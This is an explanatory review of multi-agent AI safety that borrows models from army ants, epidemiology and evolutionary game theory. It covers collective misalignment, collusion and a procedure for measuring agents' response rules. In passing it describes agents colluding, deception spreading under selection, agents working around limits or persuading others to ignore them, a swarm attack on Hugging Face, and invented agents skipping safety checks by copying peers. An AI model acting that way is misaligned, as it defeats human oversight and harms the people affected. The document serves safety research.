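# Studying the risks of interacting AI agents with methods from collective behaviour, ecology and evolutionary biology

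## Why research on animal groups is applied to AI agents

When many AI programs act in the same place at once, they read each other's messages, copy each other's choices and compete for the same resources. The group can then do harm that none of its members would do alone. Biologists have spent decades working out how ant colonies, epidemics, ecosystems and evolving populations behave. Researchers in AI safety, who try to prevent harm from AI systems, have begun to apply biologists' methods to groups of AI programs. Most of this work on AI is a few years old.

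An early example involved much simpler software. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) described how a researcher in his laboratory looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book, and found an asking price of over a million dollars. Two sellers had new copies, and each used a program that set its price based on the other's. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), one program charged 99.83% of the rival's price and the other charged 127% of it. Each full round of adjustments therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27 (0.9983 × 1.27). At that rate, a price doubles roughly every three rounds, and a $100 book reaches $23 million in about 52 rounds. The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers noticed.

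Neither program malfunctioned. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either one would set a price and keep it there. The prices kept rising because the product of the two programs' multipliers was greater than one, which is a property of the pair. If the higher-priced seller had charged 100.1% of its rival's price, the product would have been slightly below one and both prices would have drifted down.

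Many researchers conclude from cases like this that testing agents one by one is not enough. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation, even though those systems will soon interact. In a small demonstration from the same paper, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to yield to the right for emergency vehicles and another to yield to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs of copies without this training. Forty scenes with an old model prove little about real traffic, but each copy followed the rule it had learned, so testing either one alone would have missed the problem.

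*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes a similar problem with information, in which agents that would not spread misinformation independently still amplify a false belief through their exchanges. Harmful group behaviour by agents that behave acceptably alone is called collective misalignment. Even testing agents as a group may miss it if the test covers only one group size. City St George's, University of London, reports that researchers in a 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that behaviour can change in kind as a group grows, so testers have to try a range of sizes. Using a deliberately simple coordination task, the researchers measured a mismatch between what individual agents prefer and what the group settles on. They do not claim to have shown a departure from human values.

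### The basic terms

An AI agent is a program, today usually based on a large language model (LLM), that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. Interacting agents make up a population. Each agent has a response rule, which is how its choices depend on what it observes other agents doing. The rule in a bookseller's program was a single multiplication. But nobody writes down an LLM agent's response rule in advance, so researchers have to estimate it by showing the agent different situations and recording what it does.

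Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, give the general form. At each step, agent *i* combines what it sees of its environment, *eᵢ*, with the information it receives from other agents, *dᵢ*, and arrives at a new internal state:

*hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1))*

The information *dᵢ* in turn depends on the previous states of all the agents. Each agent therefore influences the others and is influenced by them, and this feedback can amplify small changes.

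Positive feedback is a process in which an action makes more of the same action more likely. Suppose each agent in a large population looks at three others at random and adopts whichever of two options, A or B, most of them hold. If a share *x* of the population holds A, the share in the next round is 3*x*² − 2*x*³, the chance that at least two of the three hold A. If 45% of agents start with A, the share falls to 42.5%, then 38.9%, and is below 2% after seven rounds. If 55% start with A, the share rises to more than 98% in the same number of rounds.

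The 50% mark in this example is a tipping point, a level beyond which a small change moves the group to a different stable state. Persuading a few agents decides what the whole group does when support is near 50%, but makes almost no difference when it is far from that level. An engineer who tests the group only at 80% support for A would wrongly conclude that it is robust to interference.

Emergence means that a group has a property that none of its members shows alone. Hammond and colleagues' standard example is a termite colony, which builds mounds proficiently even though a single termite may be incapable of building one. Effects that simply add up are not emergent, such as the thousand unwanted emails that result when a thousand agents send one each.

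### What biology offers

Biologists who study ants face much the same problem as researchers who study populations of AI agents. AIhub's *#NeurIPS2021 invited talks round-up* (2022) describes the work of Radhika Nagpal, who studies army ants and builds robots inspired by them. She wants to know how large groups of individuals, each following local rules with a limited view, produce complex behaviour on a scale far beyond any one of them. The study of collective behaviour uses those local rules to explain the group pattern. Applied to AI, this approach could let researchers predict something about a thousand agents by measuring how one agent responds to others.

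Epidemiology studies how things spread. Its central quantity is the reproduction number, which for AI agents is the average number of agents to which one affected agent passes a message or behaviour. An outbreak can grow when this number is above one and tends to die out when it is below one. Safety work can therefore aim to keep the number below one, which can stop an epidemic without stopping every transmission.

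Evolutionary game theory models which strategies become more common over time. In its basic equation, the replicator dynamics, strategies that do better than the population average grow in share. How well a strategy does often depends on how common it is. Cheating can work well among trusting partners and badly among other cheats, so testing a strategy against one set of partners is weak evidence of whether it will survive among another.

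Ecologists study whether populations that compete for the same resources can coexist, and whether a system returns to its previous state after a shock. AI agents also compete for resources, such as computing power or access to a service. A service that can handle each agent's demand separately may fail when all the agents use it at once.

These tools do not suit every problem. *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course on cooperation between AI systems, suggests that, roughly, game theory, which analyses choices between strategic players, may work better for a few agents in high-stakes encounters, and complex-systems theory for very many interactions that matter little individually. Two agents negotiating a merger are an example of the first case and a million shopping agents of the second, but many real cases will fall in between.

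### How the approach developed

For a long time, ideas mostly passed from the study of animals to engineering. The Australian Army Research Centre describes swarm intelligence as arising in decentralised, self-organising systems whose members follow simple patterns of behaviour. Engineers wanted to build systems with this property. Meyer (2018), in *What ants can teach us about collaboration*, says that many industries, including Australian winemaking, optimise their operations with algorithms derived from watching ants. In 2014, Justin Werfel and colleagues showed that simple robots modelled on termites could build large structures with no central coordinator.

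Other researchers worried about unwanted group behaviour. Jeffrey Mogul wrote about emergent misbehaviour in computer systems in 2006. In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a field called "machine behaviour", which would study AI systems, including how these systems act in groups, somewhat as biologists study animals. The same year David Manheim catalogued ways several AI systems can fail together, mostly by optimising too hard for imperfect measures of what their designers want. By 2024 people were also moving between the fields. That year Advai, a British AI company, announced that Matthew Lutz, who had studied collective intelligence in ant colonies, would now model groups of AI agents.

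A 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, brought much of this together. Its 44 authors came from universities, AI companies and safety organisations. Later that year, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, focused on systemic risks, which can harm a large part of society. It describes two scenarios. In the first, AI agents trading power in an electricity grid herd and make prices volatile, or start to collude without any agreement. In the second, many separate assessments of a person in a welfare system feed into one another until they amount to a social score that nobody decided to create.

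Darius and colleagues also sort risks by the feedback between agents, which they draw in Agentology, a diagram language they invented. This groups risks by the structure of the interaction instead of by the type of model or application, according to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*. An engineer can then look for a dangerous structure before anything has failed. But a scenario only shows that a failure could happen, and experiments or records from working systems are needed to find out how often it does.

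Some researchers who want to study AI agents as populations think animals are the wrong starting point. Ferrarotti and colleagues stress that LLM agents start with a great deal of knowledge, including expectations about social life learned in training, and call for a "sociology of machines". In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that rogue agents may be forming tribes instead of swarms. Both objections have merit. An ant model may fit agents that react to a few simple signals, but it needs much more checking when agents read and interpret long messages.

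### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues separate the ways a group can fail from the conditions that make failure likelier. They name three failure modes:

- Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal and still choose incompatible actions, as the two driving models did.
- Conflict happens when agents have different but overlapping goals and end up with a result that they could have improved for at least one of them at no cost to the rest. Wars and exhausted fisheries both qualify.
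- Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. The report cites evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms appear to have adapted to one another and raised prices for drivers.

Distinguishing miscoordination from conflict and collusion matters for forecasting because better communication and reasoning will probably remove much miscoordination, while more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse.

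Of the seven risk factors, three come mainly from game theory and security research. Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something that another needs, which gives the first agent a chance to deceive the second. Commitment and trust problems arise when agents can't make promises that others can rely on, or can't back out of threats they should drop. Multi-agent security covers attacks that need several agents, for example when a person gets one model to do the harmless-looking half of a job and another to do the rest.

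The other four factors draw on complex-systems science, and they are where the biological methods do most of their work.

*Network effects* come from who is connected to whom, and a small change in the connections can alter the behaviour of the whole group. In one harmless case, AI bots meant to enliven an online forum talked among themselves and sidelined the human users. If many agents run on the same few models, they may also share weaknesses and fail together.

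*Selection pressures* determine which behaviours last. Hammond and colleagues compare the training of a single model to the development of one organism. The counterpart to evolution comes after training, when developers, customers and regulators decide which models to copy, replace or ban. Deception can spread even if nobody wants deceptive agents, as long as people keep the agents that win and deception helps agents win.

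*Destabilising dynamics* include feedback loops, endless cycles and sudden shifts. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes amid a burst of automated trading. Researchers later concluded that fast trading algorithms contributed to this "flash crash" but did not cause it. The episode is good evidence that automated systems can amplify a shock faster than people can react, but not that they can start a crash without an initial shock.

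*Emergent agency* is the possibility that a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack. This was the most speculative part of the report. In 2025 the authors knew of no example among advanced AI agents, and they offered a case study for every risk factor except this one. The subject has since become less remote. *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, from CBS News, describes how OpenAI agents divided up the work of attacking the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Dividing up work does not by itself show that the group had a goal of its own.

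### Other places to start

An economist would approach the bookshop problem by examining incentives and rules. *Institutional AI* (2026) takes this approach to AI agents. It acknowledges that aligned models can form an unstable group, and it describes a threshold past which correcting individual agents no longer restores order. It proposes governance because an organisation's structure can itself cause failure. This approach has a long record in human affairs, and it offers remedies that biology does not, such as liability and market rules.

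Mechanism design tends to assume that agents reach the outcome the rules were designed to produce. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is the best strategy. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of automated bidders in such auctions, whose bids can be unstable and never settle at their true values. An institution may therefore have a good equilibrium that its members never reach, and methods that follow a population over time can help show when that will happen.

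Engineers of distributed systems, in which many computers share a task, would simply cap the booksellers' prices. They contain failures with limits, pauses and isolation, and do not need to know why each component behaves as it does. This is probably the right first step for many AI deployments, but it is harder to apply when an agent can interpret a refusal and try another route. Hammond and colleagues also warn that established security designs may force a poor trade-off between safety and usefulness in large groups of agents. Even where limits are used, biological models can help engineers decide where to put them and how strict to make them.

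The most direct objection is that better alignment of each model, meaning closer agreement between its behaviour and what its user or developer wants, would remove most of the problem. This is a strong objection, because an agent that refuses to attack a computer system will also refuse when another agent suggests it, provided the refusal holds up under social pressure. But aligning each agent with its user does not settle disputes between users, as in the case of the two bookselling programs, which both did what their owners had set them up to do.

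Improvement can also make agents more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tests this in simulated financial markets by replacing conventional trading algorithms with LLM agents of varying ability. When agents err independently, their mistakes cancel out. When they err together, the mistakes persist however many agents there are. A standard formula shows why. If each agent's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average error of *n* agents has variance

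*σ² × [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]*

If 100 agents make independent errors, the typical error of their average estimate is a tenth of one agent's error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of the average is more than half of one agent's error, and adding another 9,900 agents barely reduces it.

In the simulations, correlation rose with the models' capability. When the agents also drew on a shared source of misleading information, the market became less stable than one with only uninformed traders. LLM agents without that shared information made the market more stable. Better models can therefore stabilise or destabilise a market, depending on how similar their errors are, which a test of a single model can't show.

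Researchers can combine these approaches to analyse a population of agents. For the biological part of the analysis, they first choose an animal comparison and check which of its features the agents share. They then measure how the agents respond to one another and use these measurements to predict whether the group will settle on a bad choice, how far errors and tactics will spread, which behaviours selection will favour and when shared resources will run out. Next, they use a real incident to test whether the predictions identify the right causes. They choose safeguards last because the choice depends on the cause. For example, a measure that slows the spread of a bad message may do nothing about a market that rewards the agents that send it.

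## What army ants show and how far the comparison holds

Army ants live by raiding, and a colony has to keep huge numbers of workers moving over rough ground. A colony of the Central and South American species *Eciton burchellii* has more than 500,000 workers, according to *Individual error correction drives responsive self-assembly of army ant scaffolds* (Lutz, Reid and colleagues, 2021). The workers set out at dawn, search the forest floor for insects and other small prey, and carry their catch home along trails that can be over 100 metres long. For weeks at a time, the whole colony moves to a new nest site every night.

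Ants with a permanent nest can clear and straighten their paths. Army ants don't have time for that, so some workers repair the trail with their bodies, gripping the ground or one another while the rest walk over them. These structures are a good test of the biological approach because researchers have studied both how individual ants behave and how the colony benefits.

### Living bridges

Biologists used to think that the bridges army ants make from their bodies were static, according to Princeton University's *Ants build 'living' bridges with their bodies, speak volumes about group intelligence* (2015). In *Army ants dynamically adjust living bridges in response to a cost–benefit trade-off*, Reid, Lutz and colleagues (2015) found that the ants adjust them continuously. The team put a V-shaped detour into the foraging trails of wild colonies of the army ant *Eciton hamatum*. The detour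 was a pair of skinny plastic platforms connected by a hinge, according to GW Magazine's *Ants That Don't Just Build Architecture, They Become It*.

In every trial, the ants started a bridge at the inner corner of the V, where the gap is narrowest. More ants then joined the outer edge, and the bridge gradually moved away from the corner, which shortened the path for the other ants. It moved further out when traffic was heavy and back toward the corner when traffic eased.

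The bridge usually stopped before reaching the position that would have made the path shortest. Simon Garnier, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine (2018) that in ecology a pattern like this "usually means there's a cost-benefit trade-off". Here the colony gives up labour, since an ant in a bridge can't hunt or carry food. Bridges also get wider as they get longer, so the number of ants in a bridge grows with the square of its length, while the distance saved grows only in proportion to the length.

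Graham, Kao and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal construction of army ant living bridges*, set out the calculation. They use the density of foraging ants on the trail, *ρ*, as a stand-in for how fast food comes in:

*ρ = (N − n/α) / f*

*N* is the number of ants on that stretch of trail, *n* is the number in the bridge and *f* is the length of the path with the bridge in place. Bridge ants tend to be smaller and worse at carrying prey, so losing one harms the colony less than losing a typical forager. The parameter *α* adjusts for this.

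The best bridge is of middling length, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 ants share a 40 cm path, which is 2.5 ants per centimetre. Each centimetre of bridge shortens the path by a centimetre, and a bridge of length *ℓ* takes the equivalent of *ℓ*²/4 ants away from foraging. A 6 cm bridge then takes away 9 foragers and raises the density to about 2.7 foragers per centimetre. A 12 cm bridge takes away 36 and lowers the density to about 2.3, which is worse than having no bridge.

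The real ants' bridge positions roughly matched the optimum in the researchers' model. But the match depends on *α*, a free parameter that Reid and colleagues set at 17.02, which means that in the model, locking 17 ants into a bridge is about as bad for the colony as losing one forager. A trade-off of this form can explain where bridges stop, although a match with no adjustable parameter would have been stronger evidence.

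The total share of a colony's workers held in bridges is also uncertain. Graham and colleagues quote an estimate of 2% to 20%. Nautilus reports 40 to 50 bridges at a time, with at most 50 ants in each. Fifty bridges of that size would hold 2,500 ants, which is 20% of a colony only if it has 12,500 members. The 2% to 20% estimate assumes up to ten bridges on every metre of trail, so 20% is best read as a rough upper limit.

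Individual ants don't do any of this arithmetic. According to AIhub, Nagpal's team proposed a simple rule in which an ant stops and becomes part of the bridge when it gets stepped on, and leaves when other ants stop walking on it. The team built soft robots that can climb over one another and showed two of them following the rule. In a simulation with many more robots, the rule reproduced the main properties of ant bridges. A simple local rule is therefore enough to produce a bridge, but this doesn't prove that ants use this one.

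Later fieldwork suggests that the real rule is a little more complicated. McCreery, Gemayel and colleagues (2022), in *Hysteresis stabilizes dynamic control of self-assembled army ant constructions*, found support for the idea that ants use separate cues, joining when a bridge is performing well and leaving when it has too many ants. Separate cues produce hysteresis, which means that the response depends on what happened before. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18°C and off at 21°C has the same property, which stops the boiler from switching on and off every minute. Similarly, a bridge adjusts to lasting changes in the ground but not to brief ones.

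The rule can fail in at least two ways, and one seems to be when traffic is too light. *Aenictus* ants, from the Old World branch of the army ants, have less traffic on their trails. *Independent evolution of a living bridge in the old world army ant lineage* reports that their bridges span only small gaps and often break down spontaneously, though this comes from a handful of observations.

The rule also leads only to nearby improvements. Graham and colleagues point out that on a curved obstacle, a growing bridge could get stuck in a position that is better than those nearby but worse than the best one. They expect this to be rare in a forest, where most obstacles are fairly straight branches.

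### Scaffolds

On steep ground, army ants make a simpler structure. Individual ants stop, grip the surface and stay there while traffic continues past them. Lutz and colleagues, who call this structure a scaffold, studied it by inserting a hinged panel covered in sandpaper into the trails of three wild *E. burchellii* colonies on Barro Colorado Island, Panama. In each of 89 trials, they set the panel at one of eight angles from 20° to 90°, waited for traffic to resume and filmed for ten minutes. They discarded four trials because of recording problems.

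The team counted a scaffold as stable if at least five ants were standing still on the panel at the end. This happened in one of 21 trials below 40° and in 52 of 64 at 40° or steeper. Ants slipped or fell more on steeper slopes in the first two minutes, but the slope no longer made a difference in the last two. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the ants also got used to the panel during those ten minutes, but scaffolds are the more obvious explanation.

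Lutz and colleagues suggest that an ant that slips and regains its grip will sometimes stay where it is. It doesn't need to know the scaffold's size or receive a signal from another ant. Iain Couzin, a co-author, says in the University of Konstanz's *Learning about system stability from ants* that each ant adjusts its behaviour based on its own experience as it crosses. This rule is a hypothesis, because the team assumed that every ant that joined a scaffold had felt some slip or disturbance, and did not directly observe each one slipping first.

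They turned the hypothesis into two equations:

*dA/dt = μPS*

*dS/dt = −βθpSA*

*A* is the number of ants in the scaffold and *S* is how slippery the surface is. In the first equation, the scaffold grows faster when more ants cross (*μ*), when more of them slip, and when a slipping ant is more likely to join (*P*). In the second, the surface becomes less slippery as the scaffold grows, at a rate that also depends on the angle (*θ*), the share of ants carrying prey (*p*) and a constant (*β*).

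Together they describe negative feedback, a process in which an action makes more of the same action less likely. The scaffold grows quickly at first, then slows down and stops when ants no longer slip. Its final size is

*A = √(2μPS₀ / pβθ)*

where *S₀* is how slippery the surface was at the start. Because of the square root, a surface that is four times as slippery ends up with a scaffold only twice as large, if everything else is equal.

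The team fitted the model to 44 trials on slopes of 50° or more. On average, it accounted for about half of the variation in a scaffold's size over time, and for about 70% when the team left out the seven trials where it did worst. The model also predicted the counts of slipping ants well, which is more impressive because the team had not used those counts to fit it. Few models of AI agents have passed a similar test.

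The equations also indicate when the rule would be dangerous. If *β* is zero, a larger scaffold does not make the surface safer. Ants keep slipping at the same rate, a steady share of them stop, and the scaffold grows as long as ants keep arriving. So the rule is safe only if stopping reduces the problem that made the ants stop.

It also works only for errors that an individual can detect. An ant notices when it loses its footing, but an AI agent that passes on a false claim may get no sign of the error.

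### Circular mills

Army ants' coordination can also fail in a well-known way. In the usual account, some ants lose contact with the main column, and each follows the scent trail or the ant in front. If the line closes into a loop, every ant strengthens the trail for the ants behind it, and they may keep circling until they die of exhaustion. Biologists call coordination through traces left in a shared environment stigmergy, and it normally holds a raid together. Following fails when no ant in the line is heading for food or the nest, because the only information left in the loop is what the followers put there.

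There is much less evidence on army ant mills than on bridges and scaffolds, and no comparable experiment shows how often mills form or how they end. Sendova-Franks, Franks and Worley (2018), in *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach*, list army ants among the animals that mill, along with fish and processionary caterpillars, and say that the benefit of milling is not yet well understood.

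They study a marine worm with algae living inside it, and suspect that milling gathers the worms into dense films, which would help the algae photosynthesise. Milling could therefore be useful in one species even if it is a fatal accident in another.

In an AI version, agent A could summarise a rumour, B cite A, C cite B, and A then treat C's report as independent confirmation. All three would become more confident although none had checked anything. Three agents passing a draft around for corrections also form a loop, but they may be improving the draft. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to check whether new information is entering the loop.

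### Lutz's argument about colonies and AI systems

Matthew Lutz worked on both the bridge and the scaffold studies. *Ant Inspiration in AI Safety* (Carruthers, 2024) describes how he started out as an architect and began programming simulated swarms and flocks to generate building forms. That led him to the structures army ants make, to fieldwork and to a PhD at Princeton. He moved to Advai in 2024 for a three-year project with the University of York. The project includes a review of AMLAS, York's framework for showing that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its intended use.

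Lutz's argument starts from how evolution acts on a colony. Because workers don't reproduce and are related to one another, natural selection operates on colonies and favours workers that cooperate for the colony's good. In army ants, millions of years of this have produced what Carruthers calls a "killing machine", a colony that strips its surroundings of prey so effectively that it has to keep moving. The intelligence belongs to the colony, not to any worker or the queen.

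Lutz then imagines developers optimising the overall performance of AI systems made of many interacting agents. Even if each agent is fairly simple and has no information about what the group is doing, the group could become highly capable, and its capabilities could be harmful.

Carruthers was writing for Advai's blog, and Advai has an interest in making the work sound important. The words "inadvertently" and "potentially destructive" appear in square brackets inside the quotations from Lutz, so they look like editorial additions, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

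Lutz's worry is closer to a successful raid, which is a disaster for the prey but goes well for the colony. A mill is quite different, because the ants in it have failed to coordinate. Better coordination would prevent the harm done by a mill but worsen the harm done by a raid.

Developers already do something like what Lutz describes when they try several arrangements of agents and keep the one that scores best. For example, a company might run teams of research agents and rank them by the number of findings their internal reviewers approve. If one team's reviewers happen to be slightly more agreeable, that team will rank first and the company will copy it. After several rounds, the company will have a system that readily approves its own findings, although nobody asked for that and no agent was told to lie.

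The essay *A Phylogeny of Agents* describes a more extreme case, a hypothetical company that is completely automated, and compares it to an ant colony made of AIs. Investors would probably judge such a company by its profits and might never look at how any single agent behaves.

The argument is strong as a warning about what developers measure, but weaker as a prediction that simple agents will become a formidable group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions results from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that swarms of agents find about as many security vulnerabilities as individual agents do, after adjusting for the amount of text they process. An ant colony can do things that one ant could never do, even with unlimited time, but most of the swarm's advantage on this task seems to have come from doing more work. The foundation adds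 that real attacks probably benefit more from coordination and working in parallel, so the question is still open.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Lutz's argument relies on workers that share an interest in the colony's success. Copies of one AI model don't necessarily share an interest, even though they can be identical and ant workers are only relatives. Two copies that negotiate for a buyer and a seller are opponents because their instructions differ. Changing those instructions can move a copy to the other side, but a worker ant can't be reassigned to a rival colony this way.

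Copies of an AI agent reliably share weaknesses, so they can fail together even when they have opposing goals. The ant comparison therefore overstates how much copies will cooperate, and it is little help in predicting how far they will make the same mistakes.

Researchers can at least test this with AI agents in a way they can't with ants. Johnson (2026) studied populations of AI agents competing for scarce resources and could vary the diversity of the underlying models separately from what each agent learned. A biologist can't easily replace half a colony with unrelated ants and keep everything else the same.

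Evolution is a looser match. Selection between groups of agents starts only after training has already given each agent much of what it can do. This selection can work as it did in ants only if groups differ, the more successful ones are kept or copied, and the copies retain whatever made those groups successful. Many companies that compare versions of a multi-agent system will meet all of these conditions, but they may do so for only a dozen rounds, whereas army ants evolved over millions of years.

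Developers, however, can look at what they are selecting. They can read the agents' messages, notice that the reviewers have become too agreeable and change the score the same day. This is the best reason to expect a better outcome than an army ant's prey gets, provided that somebody checks. The Cooperative AI Foundation found little evidence of such checks in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish about their models. The only multi-agent evaluations it found there were some basic tests of group capabilities in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

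The comparison is weakest for the rules that individuals follow. An ant in a bridge responds to footsteps in much the same way from one day to the next, whereas an AI agent reads long messages, makes plans, and may change its behaviour because of a single sentence about the purpose of the task.

An AI agent may even respond to how its group is described. The forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* speculates that models that come to see themselves as members of a swarm may start to imitate others, accept tasks that don't serve their own goal and put the collective first. There is little evidence for this so far. But if it's right, calling a group of agents a swarm could make it behave more like one, an effect with no equivalent in ants.

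Planning could prevent some of the failures that ants suffer. An AI agent can consider a distant option that a growing bridge would never reach, or notice that it has read the same claim three times from one original source. It can also explain its choice, although the explanation doesn't always accurately describe what caused it. But planning also creates problems that ants don't have, because an agent can work around a limit or persuade another agent to ignore it.

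An observer can also assume more about army ants than about AI agents. Garnier could guess that an oddly placed bridge reflected a trade-off, because natural selection tends to eliminate colonies that waste workers. Natural selection has also made the bridges robust. *Stability and Responsiveness in a Self-Organized Living Architecture*, a 2013 study, found that bridges are most stable when traffic rises and falls about every three seconds, which helps them withstand the normal fluctuations on a trail, but that they respond quickly when traffic changes suddenly.

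A newly assembled group of AI agents has no such history. Its odd behaviours may have no hidden benefit, and the fact that it runs smoothly today is little evidence of how it will cope with a sudden change. Someone used to studying ant colonies could easily trust it too much.

### From analogy to model

Lutz's use of army ants is so far an analogy. The bridge and scaffold models describe ants, the tests at Nagpal's laboratory used real and simulated robots, and none of this work fits an army-ant model to agents built on language models. *Fishing for the answer* (Lutz and Duri, 2024), which studied how information passes between GPT-4 agents, drew on research into fish schools instead.

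Fitting the scaffold model to AI agents would not be especially hard. Suppose 20 coding agents work on the same program, and each has instructions to stop and help with repairs when one of its tests fails. Researchers could count how often tests fail (the equivalent of slipping), how often an agent stops in response (*P*), and how much each additional helper reduces the failure rate (roughly, *β*). They could estimate these quantities with five agents and predict what happens with 20. If the helpers fix the program, work should slow down briefly and recover. If they get in one another's way, *β* is close to zero or negative, and the model predicts that more and more agents will stop until hardly any work gets done.

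If the prediction failed, the agents might be reading one another's status messages and stopping because others had stopped, in which case the scaffold model would be the wrong choice.

Until someone runs tests like this, people can draw almost any lesson from ants. An opinion piece published by O'Reilly draws a hopeful one from the carpenter ant *Camponotus sanctus*. When a colony looks for a new nest, single ants may choose wrongly 43% of the time, while the colony is right up to 95% of the time. The piece suggests that AI systems in a group could correct one another's errors and biases in a similar way.

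The numbers are plausible if the ants' errors are independent. In a simple majority vote, about 135 voters who are each right 57% of the time would together be right 95% of the time. But 135 copies of one model that share a misconception would mostly vote for the same wrong answer. The carpenter ant example supports the hopeful conclusion only for agents whose errors differ, and the piece acknowledges that swarms need real diversity. It also notes that ant colonies evolved to survive, not to be ethical.

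A few questions help to judge any comparison of this kind, whether the animals are ants, fish or wolves:

- What does each individual respond to, and has anyone measured the same response in the AI agents?
- Do the agents share a goal, or only a design?
- What gets kept or copied, the single agent or the whole group, and which score decides?
- When agents respond to a problem, does their response make the problem smaller?
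- Has the group already come through the sort of shock that it is supposed to withstand?
- Could the agents change their behaviour after reading about the group, its purpose or its rules?
- Does the comparison predict a number or a pattern that could turn out to be wrong?

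## Measuring how AI agents respond to one another

Researchers can use a model developed for animals to make testable predictions about AI agents only if someone has measured how those agents respond to one another. Biologists measure responses by changing one thing in an animal's surroundings and recording what it does, as Lutz's team did with the hinged panel on army ant trails. The same approach works for AI agents, and is in one way easier because a researcher can put the same agent in the same situation a thousand times.

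### The procedure

Suppose a company has 200 AI agents that maintain its software. Each agent should run a slow safety check before it changes anything, but it can skip the check and finish sooner. The company wants to know how many agents will skip the check once they can see what the others do. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The researcher starts by writing down what counts as an agent, what each one can observe and what it can change. Copies of the same model count as different kinds of agent if they have different instructions. *Agentic Microphysics* lists other details to record: who can send messages to whom, whose actions each agent can see and how soon, whether agents act in turn or all at once, what they remember, and which tools they have. In this example, each agent sees the latest decisions of three random colleagues and remembers nothing else.

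Next, the researcher gives agents the task with no information about colleagues, and 20% of them skip the check. This is the baseline.

The researcher then repeats the task and adds a made-up record of what three colleagues did. The record has to be made up because real colleagues would be working on the same task. If the check were unusually slow that day, they might all skip it for that reason and appear to be copying one another.

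| Colleagues who skipped the check, out of three | Agents that then skip it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 90% |

This table is an estimate of the agents' response rule. With 100 trials per row, the middle figures have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and halving that margin takes 400 trials per row. When agents can see many peers, researchers usually fit a curve instead of filling in a table.

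The rule now gives a prediction. If a share *x* of the agents skip the check in one round, the share in the next round should be

*0.10(1 − x)³ + 0.35 × 3x(1 − x)² + 0.65 × 3x²(1 − x) + 0.90x³*

Each term is the chance of seeing a certain number of colleagues skip the check, multiplied by the matching figure in the table. The share starts at 20%, rises to 26% after one round, 39% after five and 46% after ten, and levels off at 50%. A company that tested its agents one at a time would expect 20%.

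Finally, the researcher runs all 200 agents together. If about half of them end up skipping the check, the response rule probably explains the group's behaviour. If 90% do, the rule is missing something. Perhaps the agents also read one another's explanations, and "the check is broken today" is more persuasive than a bare record of who skipped it. The researcher can test this by adding explanations to the made-up records and measuring the agents' responses again.

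### Controls

An agent's choice can depend on factors unrelated to its peers, such as the order of a list. *Agentic Microphysics* describes an experiment in which LLM agents browsed a feed of 48 news items and chose which ones to endorse. The researchers reshuffled the items each time and varied whether the agents could see how many likes each item had.

The agents chose almost exclusively from the first few items. They were more likely to choose an item near the top if it had any likes, but additional likes made no consistent difference, and they rarely chose items further down, even those with many likes. If every agent had seen the items in the same order, most would have endorsed the same few, which would have looked like copying. The full study is an unpublished manuscript, so its details are hard to check, but experimenters can easily guard against this effect. In the software example,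 the researcher should shuffle the order of the options, their labels and the colleagues' names.

The wording of the prompt, the model and the size of the group can also affect how agents respond to one another. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, varied all three in a guessing game. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten agents use the same strategy, they all guess the same number and their total is a multiple of ten, so to reach a target of 203, some agents have to guess higher than others.

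In 7,150 preliminary games, with groups of 3 to 15 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each additional agent lowered the odds of winning by about 8%. Riedl then ran 200 groups of ten with each of three prompts. The first contained only the game's instructions, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added advice to think about what the other agents might do. The prompts changed how the agents coordinated, but how often they won did not differ significantly.

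The choice of model made more difference. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Groups running Qwen3 won about as often as those running GPT-4.1, but some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning while trying to interpret the group's feedback. A result for one model in groups of ten is therefore weak evidence about other models or groups of a thousand.

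Researchers also need many separate runs of the whole population. When two hundred agents read one another's messages, an accident in the first minute can influence all of them, so they are not independent observations. A run in which 90% of the agents skip the check therefore counts as a single observation.

### Agentic microphysics and the interactionist paradigm

*Agentic Microphysics* builds a research programme around this kind of measurement. The name refers to the level of study, the exchanges in which one agent's output becomes another's input. The method, called generative safety, is to deliberately produce a harmful pattern from specified local conditions.

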